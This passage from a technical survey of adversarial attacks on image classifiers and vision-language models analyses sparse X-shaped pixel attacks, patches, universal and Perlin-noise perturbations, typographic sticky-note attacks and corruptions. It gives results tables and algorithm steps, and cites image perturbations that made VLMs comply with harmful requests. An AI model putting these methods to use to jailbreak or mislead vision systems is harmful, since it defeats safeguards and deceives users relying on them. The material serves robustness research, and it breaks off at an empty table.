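The table gives the success rates on ResNet-50 for one patch designed to make classifiers output the label "plate". An attack succeeds if it changes the label of a picture that ResNet-50 classified correctly.

| Position of the patch | 50 × 50 pixels (5% of the image) | 25 × 25 pixels (1.25%) |
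|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 32% | 15% |
| Random | 39% | 19% |
| Guided by the object | 46% | 21% |
| Best position for each image | 84% | 79% |

The smaller patch, which covers about as much of the picture as the X does, worked on 15% of the images when its position was fixed, but 79% of the images had at least one position where it would have worked. Placing the patch over the object worked only a few percentage points more often than placing it at random, so the most damaging position is often not the obvious one. Kimhi and colleagues found that most of the highly sensitive positions lie on the object, but much of the object is not especially sensitive.

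The last row counts a picture as a success if any one of thousands of attempts works, so its figures are best read as an upper limit on what this patch could achieve through position alone. The patches also cover part of the picture, so some successes may come from hiding part of the object. XSPA hides much less because its lines are thin and the cap prevents it from replacing colours completely.

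A poor position weakens the attack much more here than in the Top-k test. For the 50-pixel patch, 52 points separate the fixed position from the best one, compared with 11 points between the X and the chosen pixels. The comparison is inexact because the models, pictures and goals all differ. Another major difference is that Kimhi and colleagues never adjusted the patch's colours to the picture, while XSPA fits its colours to each photograph. An attacker who can refit the colours can probably make up for much of the disadvantage of a poor position.

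### Patches against systems that write text

Captioning and question-answering systems often return only text, which gives the attacker less information. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HardPatch, an attack that finds vulnerable regions from this text alone. HardPatch divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid and blacks out one region at a time. A text encoder measures how far each new answer is from the original. HardPatch then starts its attack with the regions that changed the answer most.

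HardPatch then fills the first region with random noise and improves it step by step. At each step, it tries 200 small random changes, keeps those that bring the answer closer to the attacker's target text, and moves the noise in their average direction. If 100 steps are not enough, it adds the next region, up to four regions in total, which make up about 8% of the picture.

To test whether the ranking helped, Ai and colleagues ran the same attack with the regions in random order. They measured how similar the system's answer was to the target text, not how often the attack succeeded. The results below are for captions by LLaVA-1.5, a successor to LLaVA.

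| Regions the attacker may change | Similarity to the target text |
|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 0.479 |
| One, most sensitive first | 0.634 |
| Two, most sensitive first | 0.725 |
| Four, in random order | 0.703 |
| Four, most sensitive first | 0.841 |

Four randomly chosen regions achieved about three-fifths of the improvement that four regions chosen by the ranking did. Two regions chosen by the ranking did slightly better than four random ones, so in this test choosing locations well helped about as much as doubling the area. The ranking helped in all twelve combinations of four systems and three tasks, with scores of 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 for random order.

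When Ai and colleagues only masked the regions, LLaVA-1.5's answers stayed very close to the originals, with a similarity of 0.916. Adding the optimised noise reduced the similarity to 0.544, so the gains did not come from hiding important content. As with XSPA, the attack depends on the fitted pixel values as well as their location.

Ranking the regions takes 49 queries, one for each masked picture. The search for noise takes 20,000 queries for the first region alone, at 200 trials per step and 100 steps. Ai and colleagues report a total of only 100 to 300 queries per image, which is inconsistent with these settings, so their claims about efficiency need checking. The comparison between the two orders is less affected, provided both attacks ran with the same settings.

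Other recent attacks also treat the choice of location as a short preliminary step. *InfraPatch* (2026), which targets VLMs adapted to infrared images, tries up to five random positions for ten steps each. If none succeeds in that time, it continues from the most promising one for up to 290 more steps. *InfraQR* (2026) considers only positions along the edge of an infrared image. It places a plain grey block at each one, finds where the block most reduces the image's similarity to its true description, and uses that position for every patch design it compares. This is good practice, because otherwise one design could look better than another only by being in a more sensitive place.

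A physical attacker may have little control over exactly where a patch appears in the image. In *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Chen and Hu (2026) printed patches, placed them in real scenes and photographed them. Such patches can be photographed from many distances and angles, so they trained them on simulated rotations, changes of size and other distortions. The printed patches made LLaVA-1.5 answer exactly "I don't know" in 75.7% of cases, compared with 87.5% when the patches were inserted digitally into COCO images. The two tests used different scenes, so printing and photography may not account for the whole drop.

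Liu, Chen and Hu varied the size of the digital patch but did not compare positions. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels succeeded in 80.7% of cases, and one with sixteen times the area raised the success rate by only seven percentage points. The attacker could make 10,000 queries and adjust the whole patch based on the system's answers. This again suggests that an attacker can often make up for a restriction on the pixels by optimizing their values.

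### What a fixed location costs

In the Top-k test, restricting which pixels the attacker could change lowered the success rate by 11 points, but the attack still succeeded more than four times out of five. This is the best estimate of the restriction's effect on an attacker who has gradients and can recolour the pixels for every picture. It comes from one encoder and 300 photographs, and from an attack that was already close to its maximum success rate.

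Being unable to choose which pixels to change probably reduces an attacker's success more when the attacker has fewer pixels or cannot adjust their colours. The patch with fixed colours lost more than half of its potential successes when its position was fixed too. A defence that protects only the most sensitive parts of an image would therefore work better against ready-made patterns than against XSPA, which can mislead an encoder through pixels that were not chosen for their sensitivity.

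## Why can one per cent of the pixels be enough?

A VLM's image encoder takes in hundreds of thousands of colour values. An attacker who can change all of them usually needs to change each one only slightly, because the small effects add up. An attacker who controls 1% of the values can reach a similar total effect by making each change about a hundred times larger. XSPA's cap of 0.25 allows changes on roughly that scale, because a dense attack, which changes every pixel, needs only about 1/255 per value to make an undefended CLIP encoder fail on most images.

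### The linear estimate

Let L be the attacker's loss, such as the true label's margin, and let g_i be its gradient for colour value i, the rate at which L rises as that value rises. For small changes δ_i,

change in L ≈ Σ_i g_i δ_i

Suppose the attacker may change only the values in a support S, each by at most ε. The best move is to shift every value in S by the full ε, downwards where g_i is positive and upwards where it is negative. This lowers L by

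gain = ε × (sum of |g_i| over S)

If all the gradients have about the same size c, an attacker who can change m values by up to ε each gains about εmc, and a dense attacker, who can change all d values, gains about εdc. The restricted attacker needs a bound d/m times larger to gain as much.

The L2 distance grows more slowly than ε. Changing m values by ε each gives a distance of ε√m. The restricted attacker's ε is d/m times larger, but it applies to only m values instead of d, so the distance is √(d/m) times larger.

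An image of 384 by 384 pixels has d = 442,368 colour values, and the X covers m = 4,596 of them, so d/m is about 96 and √(d/m) is about 9.8. The table compares the X with the dense attack that has the same estimated gain, assuming both change every value they cover by the maximum allowed.

| | Dense attack | Fixed X |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 442,368 | 4,596 |
| Change per value | 0.0026 (0.66/255) | 0.25 (about 64/255) |
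| Sum of all changes | 1,149 | 1,149 |
| L2 distance | 1.7 | 16.9 |

These figures are estimates. A change of 0.66/255 is less than one step on the usual 256-level scale, so an ordinary image file could not store it. The nearest equivalent would be to change about two-thirds of the values by one step and leave the rest unchanged.

In the invented dog picture from earlier, the true label led by a margin of 3. Suppose the gradient sizes add up to 1,200 over the whole picture. A dense attack then removes the lead with a bound of 3/1,200 = 0.0025. If the X holds one ninety-sixth of that total, or 12.5, an attack limited to the X needs a bound of 3/12.5 = 0.24, which is just within XSPA's cap.

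### Why chosen pixels do better

The gain depends on the sum of |g_i| over the support, so an attacker who can pick any m values should pick those with the largest |g_i|. Saliency Top-k does this, which is consistent with its 11-point lead over the X.

Choosing which values to change helps more when the gradient sizes are more uneven. For example, an image might have ten values with gradient sizes 6, 5, 2 and seven 1s, which add up to 20. Two values picked at random contribute 4 on average, so an attacker who changes only those two needs a bound five times as large as an attacker who changes all ten. The best two contribute 11, which lowers the factor to 1.8. If all ten gradients were the same size, choosing would not help.

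For a rough estimate at the scale of a photograph, suppose the gradients follow a normal distribution around zero. The most sensitive 1% of the values would then account for 3% to 4% of the total gradient magnitude, three to four times as much as an average 1%. Changing them by up to 0.25 would match a dense bound of a little over 2/255 instead of 0.66/255. Top-k would gain somewhat less because it has to take whole pixels, and a pixel's three values may not all be sensitive. It would gain more if real gradients are less even than a normal distribution.

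### What the theory predicts

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a version of the square-root rule in *Robustness of classifiers*. They drew a random subspace, a set of m directions that the attacker may combine freely, and asked how far the attacker must move within it to change the label. They called this semi-random noise because the subspace is random but the attacker chooses the worst point in it. With m = d this is an ordinary dense attack, and with m = 1 it is random noise, where the attacker can choose only the strength.

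For a linear classifier with d input dimensions, the shortest successful attack within a random m-dimensional subspace is very likely to be close to √(d/m) times as long as the shortest dense attack, as long as m is not too small. This explains why random noise, where m = 1, is usually harmless. With 442,368 input values, the noise has to be about 665 times as long as the best dense attack to change the classification. With 1% of the dimensions, the factor is only 10.

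Neural networks are not linear, so Fawzi and colleagues also needed a condition on the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. They measured its curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. A flat boundary has room for a ball of any size. For large m, the proof needs the ball's radius to be at least 5d/m times the image's distance from the boundary, or about 480 times for the X's dimensions. The factor then lies between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m), or between about 8.6 and 14 for a random subspace as large as the X's.

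This condition is demanding, and Fawzi and colleagues could not measure the curvature directly in so many dimensions. They instead plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries were nearly flat except at the corners where three classes meet. These corners don't violate the proof's condition, which applies to the boundary between one pair of classes at a time.

They also measured the factor on 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and dataset, including two VGG networks on ImageNet. When restricted to 1% of the dimensions, the attack had to move an average of 4% to 10% further than √(d/m) predicts. This agreement is stronger evidence for the rule than the plots are, though it comes from convolutional networks older than CLIP.

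The rule for a limit on each value is different, and Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, combined the two. They found that an attack's success rate depends on the bound and the number of free dimensions only through

ε × (m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p identifies the norm. For L2, p and q are both 2, which gives the square root. For L∞, q is 1 and the success rate depends on εm/d, as in the linear estimate. The formula works less well for L1 (p = 1), which limits the sum of all changes.

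In their main experiment, Godfrey and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they picked a random set of colour values and used projected gradient descent (PGD), a step-by-step search like XSPA's, to change only those values. They repeated this for eight set sizes and eight bounds. Smaller sets needed larger bounds. When they multiplied each bound by m/d, the curves for the different sizes almost coincided. At a given bound, success fell substantially only once the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. The X covers well under 10%, so it needs a large bound.

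Choosing the values at random also removes the need to assume that the gradients are equal, because a random set of m values holds on average m/d of their total size. The X is not random, and it may hold more than m/d of the total because its lines cross near the middle of the image, where photographers tend to put the main object.

In one example, Fawzi and colleagues restricted the attacker to a structured subspace made up of combinations of shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". This left about 1 dimension in 228. The resulting picture looked the same as the original, yet the classifier called it a pineapple. The example shows that the permitted changes need not look random, though a single picture cannot establish that the rule holds for shapes.

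### Does high dimension explain the vulnerability?

Some theorists go further and argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in certain high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space. If images were spread through such a space, almost all of them would lie close to a decision boundary, whatever the classifier.

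Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this by shrinking high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, so that the number of values changed while the content stayed the same. They found that each class of real images occupies a small region of the space, and that the region's share of the space shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. The proofs do not apply here because they assume that classes are spread out. Attacks still became easier as resolution rose, on both standard and robustness-enhanced networks. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the networks.

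The linear estimate does not depend on how images are distributed, but it takes the gradients as given, so it does not explain why training produces networks whose many small gradients add up to so much.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that forcing a particular wrong label takes only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and that the gap narrows as resolution rises. XSPA's results fit this, with a targeted success rate of 83% and an untargeted rate of 87% in the same runs.

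### Where the estimate breaks down

The linear estimate is most reliable for small changes, and 64 steps out of 256 is not small. The X moves the image about ten times further from the original than the matching dense attack would, so the estimate holds only if the loss stays close to linear over that longer distance. If part of the network stops responding after a change of 30 steps, the other 34 add nothing there, and the estimate overstates the X's effect. Curvature can also help the attacker, because XSPA recalculates the gradient at every iteration and can find colours that the gradient of the original photograph did not point to.

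Colour values also have to stay between 0 and 1, so some cannot change by the full 0.25. Partly for this reason, the average change on the lines was about 0.17, which lowers the matching dense bound to just under 0.5/255.

Uneven gradients can raise or lower the estimate. If the X crosses a sensitive part of a photograph and holds 3% of the total gradient, the matching dense bound rises to almost 2/255. If it crosses mostly empty sky, the bound may be far below 0.66/255. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three for a typical photograph, and by more for an unusual one.

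### How little a dense attack needs

If the estimate is roughly right, a dense attack with a bound near 0.66/255 should make an undefended encoder fail about as often as XSPA does. The closest published tests use a bound of 1/255.

*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack cut undefended CLIP's accuracy from 59.69% to 1.15% on ImageNet, and from 85.66% to 14.67% on Caltech101, a dataset of about 100 kinds of object. The bound was probably 1/255, which is common in tests of CLIP defences. For example, *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) follows earlier work in using ten steps of PGD on 16 datasets, mainly with a bound of 1/255.

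Caltech101 is the better comparison for XSPA because its number of labels is close to the 80 in the COCO test. The dense attack left about 15% of Caltech101 images correctly classified, and XSPA's best run left 13% of the COCO photographs. By the linear estimate, a dense attack at 1/255 has about one and a half times the gain of the X, so it might be expected to do more damage than XSPA. The encoders, images and attack methods differ, and XSPA took many more steps, so the results support little more than the estimate's order of magnitude.

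Some defences fail at slightly higher bounds. TTE, for example, combines the model's outputs for several transformed copies of each image. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, it raised CLIP's average accuracy at 1/255 to 33.28%, but every model tested had very low accuracy at 4/255. In *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), TTE's accuracy on 12 datasets fell below 10% by 4/255 and almost to zero at 16/255.

Tests on systems that write text usually start at higher bounds. In *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used white-box access to make four such systems comply with harmful requests. The table gives the attacks' success rates on the AdvBench set of requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

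| System | No perturbation | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 42.77% | 97.12% | 99.23% |
| Qwen2-VL | 1.73% | 99.23% | 99.04% |
| Phi3 | 0.58% | 99.81% | 99.81% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.58% | 88.05% | 88.44% |

Raising the bound from 4/255 to 16/255 hardly changed the results, so the smallest bound that works is probably well below 4/255. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) shows a similar pattern for ordinary questions about pictures. LLaVA-1.5, apparently with its standard encoder, scored 54.55 on clean images, 14.04 at 4/255 and 12.48 at 8/255.

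The search method also affects how small a bound appears to be enough. Wang and colleagues wanted to make the systems output exact sentences of their choosing. Plain PGD failed on LLaVA, so they switched to Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and used a smooth formula to keep every value within the bound. This succeeded in 83% to 100% of cases on LLaVA, depending on the prompt. A failed dense attack is therefore weak evidence that its bound was too small.

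### Raising the cap on the X

The estimate also implies that XSPA's success rate should climb gradually as its cap rises. Each photograph has its own margin, and the attack succeeds once the gain exceeds it, so raising the cap should make the attack succeed first on photographs with small margins and later on those with larger ones.

Hu and colleagues observed this in the March version, where they varied the cap for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on their 300 COCO photographs. The success rate rose smoothly from 23% at the smallest cap to 70% at the largest. The encoder misclassifies 3% of the photographs without any attack, so the attack at the smallest cap caused errors on about 20% of the photographs.

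The test shows that XSPA depends heavily on strong colour changes, since most of its successes disappear when the cap is low. A description of the attack therefore needs to include the cap as well as the number of pixels. The test does not confirm the linear estimate, because success would rise smoothly with the cap for almost any model whose margins differ between photographs. A sharper test would attack every pixel of the same photographs with caps 96 times smaller. If the estimate holds, the two success curves should nearly coincide, as they did for Godfrey and colleagues' random sets.

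The estimate also implies that doubling the number of pixels should help the attack about as much as doubling the cap. Consistent with this, widening the lines sharply raised XSPA's success, but the published results do not compare increasing the pixel count and the cap by the same factor.

### Do the lines gain from crossing many patches?

A long line crosses many of the patches that a vision transformer turns into tokens. Suppose the encoder divides a 384 by 384 pixel image into 576 patches, each 16 pixels wide. Two lines from corner to corner would cross about 48 of them. A square block with the same number of pixels would touch between 9 and 16, while scattered pixels could reach all 576.

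In the linear estimate, the number of patches containing altered pixels makes no difference, because only the sum of the gradients counts. The number could matter if each token responds less and less as its patch changes more, since the attacker would then do better to spread the changes out. But a single altered patch can affect the representation of the whole picture, because the transformer's attention layers pass information between all the tokens.

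Hu and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the encoder. This method uses gradients to highlight the image regions that contributed most to an output. On clean photographs, the highlighted region was mostly the main object, such as an elephant or a stop sign. After the attack, it was often more diffuse or had moved to the background. They conclude that the X's influence spreads beyond its lines.

The heatmaps show that the effect extends beyond the altered pixels, but any successful attack might produce similar heatmaps. If a model no longer answers "elephant", the image regions that influence its answer will probably change too, whether the attacker altered a line or a block. Without heatmaps for an equally successful attack on a compact area, we cannot tell whether reach made a difference.

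The comparisons between shapes do not settle it either. The X did best among seven shapes of equal size, but the shapes differ in how many patches they cross and which parts of the picture they cover. Top-k's pixels probably reach more patches than the X does, but Top-k also selects them for their large gradients. In Botocan and colleagues' tests, scattered pixels worked better on some models and compact squares on others.

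An experiment could separate the two effects by comparing supports with the same number of pixels and the same total gradient, but spread over different numbers of patches. Until someone runs that experiment, reach remains a plausible extra advantage for the X, though the linear estimate can explain the rough size of the effect without it.

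## Can one pattern, the same on every image, be enough?

XSPA draws its lines in the same place on every photograph but recolours them for each one. A universal perturbation is more restricted because it adds the same values to every image. On models without defences, a single pattern can still change the output for most images. Some effective patterns come from a formula with only two or four settings, and an attacker who writes a misleading word on a note needs no computation.

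### Computing a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such patterns exist for large image classifiers. Their method builds a pattern v from a set of training images:

1. Start with v = 0 and take the first image x.
2. If adding v already changes the classifier's label for x, move on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that pushes x + v into a different label, and add it to v.
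4. If v now exceeds the norm limit, replace it with the nearest pattern within the limit.
5. Go through the images repeatedly until v changes the label on the desired share of them.

"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" computed patterns on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 50,000 others. With an L∞ cap of 10/255, a single pattern for each of six classifiers changed 78% to 94% of the labels on the new photographs. The rates on the training photographs were at most two percentage points higher, so the patterns hardly depended on which photographs were used to compute them. Even a pattern computed from 500 photographs changed over 30% of the labels on one classifier, GoogLeNet.

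The linear estimate from the previous section helps to explain what makes this possible. Averaged over many images, the change in the attacker's loss is

average change ≈ Σ_i ḡ_i δ_i

where ḡ_i is the average gradient for colour value i. Suppose that three images have gradients of 3, 1 and −2 for the same value. An attacker who fits the change to each image gains 2ε on average from that value. An attacker with a single pattern gains only 0.67ε, because the gradients partly cancel out. If the gradients of different images were unrelated, the averages would shrink towards zero as the attacker added images, and the pattern would not work on new ones. The high success rates therefore suggest that many images share directions in which the classifier is sensitive.

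Different classifiers also share some of these directions. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern on one classifier and tried it on another, it changed 39% to 74% of the labels.

### Universal perturbations against CLIP

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed universal perturbations for CLIP-style encoders. At each step, they added the current pattern to a batch of ImageNet photographs and measured the cosine similarity between each altered photograph's vector and the original's. They then adjusted the pattern to lower that similarity, while keeping it within an L∞ cap of 12/255. The method requires no labels or captions.

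To make the pattern transfer to other models, the researchers compute it on many surrogate models. Their largest collection has 64 encoders, and each step uses 16 of them. The selection favours encoders that the pattern does not yet disturb much, but also includes ones that have rarely been used.

They tested the patterns on nine encoders outside the collection, including OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The table shows how much of their original accuracy these encoders lost on average.

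| Surrogates available | Loss on ImageNet | Average loss on eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 69.2% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 63.4% | 75.6% |

Huang and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they are relative losses in accuracy. An encoder with 70% accuracy on clean images and a relative loss of 63.4% would fall to about 26% accuracy. The pattern would make it misclassify at least 63.4% of the images it had classified correctly. The share could be higher, because the pattern may also turn some wrong answers into right ones.

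The loss varied widely between datasets. It was 88% on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, and 57% on STL10, which has nearly the same ten categories at a higher resolution. The average over eight datasets may therefore overstate the effect on ordinary photographs.

Huang and colleagues also tested the 64-surrogate pattern on four systems that write text, whose encoders were not among the surrogates either. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people.

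| System | Loss in CIDEr, COCO captions | Loss in accuracy, OK-VQA questions |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 64.1% | 53.7% |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 53.3% | 28.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 17.6% |

A pattern computed without any of these systems, their encoders or their test images therefore made all four noticeably worse. The caption scores don't measure how many captions were wrong, because CIDEr can also fall when a caption becomes vaguer or uses different words.

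These patterns are untargeted, but Huang and colleagues also computed targeted ones, which pull every image towards the same chosen text. A pattern may spoil an answer without producing the one the attacker chose, and *VisInject* (2026) scores the two effects separately in its tests of 21 universal images. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to text, where the attacker puts the same replacement word into every caption.

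### Patterns from a formula

The patterns above set every colour value in the image separately. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) tried patterns with only four settings, made with procedural noise, which graphics programmers use to generate textures.

The best-known kind is Perlin noise, which Ken Perlin developed in the 1980s to make computer-generated surfaces in films look natural. It starts from a grid with a random direction at each corner and blends between the corners to produce a smooth random function p(x, y). Co and colleagues add up several copies of p at different scales and pass the sum through a sine function:

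S(x, y) = Σ_{n=1}^{Ω} p(2^{n−1} x / λ_x, 2^{n−1} y / λ_y)

G(x, y) = sin(2π φ S(x, y))

The wavelengths λ_x and λ_y set the width and height of the shapes, and Ω sets how many layers of finer detail to add. The sine turns the smooth variation in S into bands, and φ controls how narrow they are. If φ is 10, G completes a full cycle each time S rises by 0.1. The attacker scales the result to the permitted perturbation size and adds it to every image.

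Co and colleagues generated 1,000 Perlin patterns with random settings and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a cap of 16/255. The table shows the error rates for one of the strongest patterns.

| Classifier | Errors on clean images | Errors with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% |
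| Inception ResNet v2, trained on attacked images | 20.1% | 45.9% |

The last classifier had practised on attacks computed from gradients, which helped but did not remove the weakness.

*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) used an even simpler pattern, a single wave that covers the image in regular stripes. Two whole numbers set how many cycles fit across and down the image. Tsuzuku and Sato tried the possible frequencies on four ImageNet classifiers and, using only the predicted labels, chose the wave that worked best on average. It changed 35% to 50% of the labels at 10/255 and 62% to 76% at 20/255. Random noise changed at most 12% and 20%, respectively.

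Tsuzuku and Sato attribute this to the structure of convolutional networks. They prove that a stack of convolutional layers, without the nonlinear steps that real networks have, responds most strongly to single waves or combinations of a few. Their tests on small images were consistent with this explanation, since networks without convolutional layers mostly lacked the weakness.

All the classifiers in these ImageNet tests are convolutional, while many CLIP encoders are vision transformers, so the success rates may not carry over. Huang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that they might. In their comparison, the nine CLIP encoders lost an average of 42% of their accuracy to a pattern computed on GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier. However, that pattern came from a much less restricted search than choosing two or four settings.

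### Writing a word on the picture

A typographic attack puts a misleading word into the picture. It exploits the ability to recognize text, which CLIP-style encoders learn in training, where the text in a picture is often related to its caption. Dai and colleagues classify typographic attacks separately from visual perturbations and consider them specific to models that handle both images and text.

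For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes of an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. For example, a clock might have a note that reads "taxi". They made a clean copy of each photograph by painting over the word in the colour of the note. The model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

| Model | Accuracy, word covered | Accuracy, word visible |
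|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.14% | 40.14% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel version | 99.22% | 33.85% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.88% | 58.00% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.48% | 96.82% |

The 99 CLIP-style encoders tested lost 26 percentage points of accuracy on average. Accuracy was lower for larger notes, and it fell by 36 points on average when a program wrote the word in a standard font instead.

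The attack might be less effective outside this two-way test, which always includes the attacker's word as a possible answer. If a user's label list included "clock" but not "taxi", the encoder could only make a mistake by choosing some other label. The test does not measure how often that would happen.

The attack works by making the model read, without hiding or distorting the object. The clean copies still contain the note but not the writing, and accuracy on them is close to 100%, so the writing must cause almost all of the errors. The two LLaVA models use the same 336-pixel OpenAI encoder, yet the one with the larger language model lost only 14 points, compared with 41 for the smaller one. This suggests that the encoder's output still contains information about the object, and a better language model can use it to tell the object from the writing.

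Typographic attacks add misleading text to a picture, whereas blur can remove details that a model needs to recognise an object. A model could therefore withstand one and be vulnerable to the other. Universal perturbations are harder to classify. Huang and colleagues' patterns often resemble buildings mixed with fragments of meaningless text, and the encoders associate them with unrelated things such as cheese, so the patterns may add false content as well as disturb what is there.

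### Blur, noise, flips and resampling

Ordinary image corruptions show how much damage a change can do without optimisation. They are not attacks, because nobody chooses them to mislead the model. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of change to the pictures in two sets of multiple-choice questions. Most kinds came in mild, medium and strong versions, which gave 133 settings in total. Their main results cover nine models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families.

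On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, 64% to 90% of the mild changes lowered a system's score by at most one percentage point. A few caused much larger losses on average across the nine systems.

| Change | Loss in accuracy on MMBench, in points |
|---|---|
| Strong dimming | 1.6 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 3.2 |
| Left-right flip | 6.9 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 |
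| Upside-down flip | 10.3 |

Strong upsampling was the most harmful, removing about two-thirds of the accuracy that the systems gain from having the picture. Strong elastic distortion, which bends the image unevenly, came next. Among the strong versions of the graded changes, only these two and zoom blur did more harm on average than turning the picture upside down. Strong noise, rotation and JPEG compression did less harm.

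Some of the losses from flips and colour inversion may be correct answers marked wrong. A left-right flip can change the correct answer to "What is to the left of the chair?", and colour inversion can change the answers to questions about colour. A proper test of robustness to these changes would remove such questions or update their answers.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that visible severity is a weak predictor of damage. Mild glass blur, for example, lowered scores by five times as many points as strong dimming, and by more than stronger glass blur did. Severity still mattered on average, since across all the graded changes the mild versions removed 1.6% of the benefit of seeing the picture and the strong versions removed 9.7%. How bad a picture looks therefore gives some indication of the risk, but doesn't reliably predict the effect of a particular change. The benchmark's designers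 also chose the severity levels, rather than basing them on measurements of what people notice.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that resampling and distortion are so harmful because they disrupt the small patches that vision transformers process, whereas dimming leaves the patches' structure intact. They did not test this explanation separately. An earlier comparison of 84 CLIP models, cited in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), also points to the encoder, whose architecture strongly affected its sensitivity to blur.

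However, damage to the encoder's output does not always reach the final answer. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that noise, blur and snow affected the answers of VLMs less than the visual features inside the models. The answers were less accurate to begin with, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

### What fitting to the image adds

Co and colleagues' tests on Inception v3 most directly show the value of fitting the pattern, because they use the same classifier, photographs and 16/255 cap throughout.

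| What the attacker adds | Errors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.3% |
| Typical random noise | 27.0% |
| A typical Perlin pattern with random settings | 57.7% |
| The best of 1,000 Perlin patterns, the same for all images | 73.2% |
| The best of 1,000 Perlin patterns for each image | 93.6% |

The largest gain, about 31 points, came from replacing random noise with a typical Perlin pattern, which required no fitting. Choosing the best single pattern for the whole collection added 15 points, and choosing a pattern for each image added another 20. Choosing for each image takes up to 1,000 queries per image, while an attacker can prepare a single pattern in advance and add it to any number of images.

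This probably understates the value of fitting the pattern to the image, because even the last attacker can only choose among 1,000 ready-made patterns, while an attacker with gradients can adjust every colour value separately. The gradient attacks in the previous section defeat undefended CLIP encoders on most images, probably with a cap of only 1/255, whereas the universal patterns here have caps of 10/255 to 20/255. The models and tests differ too much to say how much larger a universal pattern's cap must be to do the same damage.

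## Do captioning and question-answering systems fail as well?

Captioning and question-answering systems also fail, but rarely in the way the attacker chose. XSPA lowered the scores of six such systems by up to 59 points for captions and 44 for answers. Hu and colleagues also checked the captions of attacked pictures for one particular false object, and the captioning system never mentioned it. All six systems date from 2023 or early 2024. Dense attacks can steer the descriptions that much newer commercial models write, but no published work appears to test XSPA, or any other attack on pixels fixed in advance, on those models.

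### From the surrogate to the written answer

Hu and colleagues compute the X on a CLIP-style surrogate, then give the finished picture to each captioning or question-answering system without adjusting it further.

How well this works depends on the target's image encoder. If the target uses the surrogate itself, the encoder produces nearly the same misleading vectors, apart from the effects of resizing, and the language model has no other information about the picture. If the target uses a different encoder, the attack works only as far as both encoders are sensitive to the same changes. CLIP-style encoders often are, as the universal patterns in the previous section showed, probably because they are trained on the same task with similar collections of captioned images. An attacker who knows nothing about the target's encoder has to hope that it resembles the surrogate, or compute the attack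 on several surrogates at once.

The encoder is also the part that takes the least compute to attack. In the four open systems that *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* covers, it holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds per picture, while an attack through the whole system ran for more than 20 minutes without success. The 3-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen share an encoder, so an attacker could prepare pictures for the larger one on modest hardware.

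Hu and colleagues used OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate in their controlled tests, but they do not say which surrogate they used for their main captioning and question-answering results. None of the six systems contains OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. If Hu and colleagues also used it for the main results, all the damage below comes from transfer between related encoders.

### Scores on six systems

The main test uses the same 300 COCO photographs as the classification test. GPT-4 grades how consistent each caption is with its photograph and whether each answer is correct.

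| System | Captions, clean | Captions, XSPA | Drop | Answers, clean | Answers, XSPA | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
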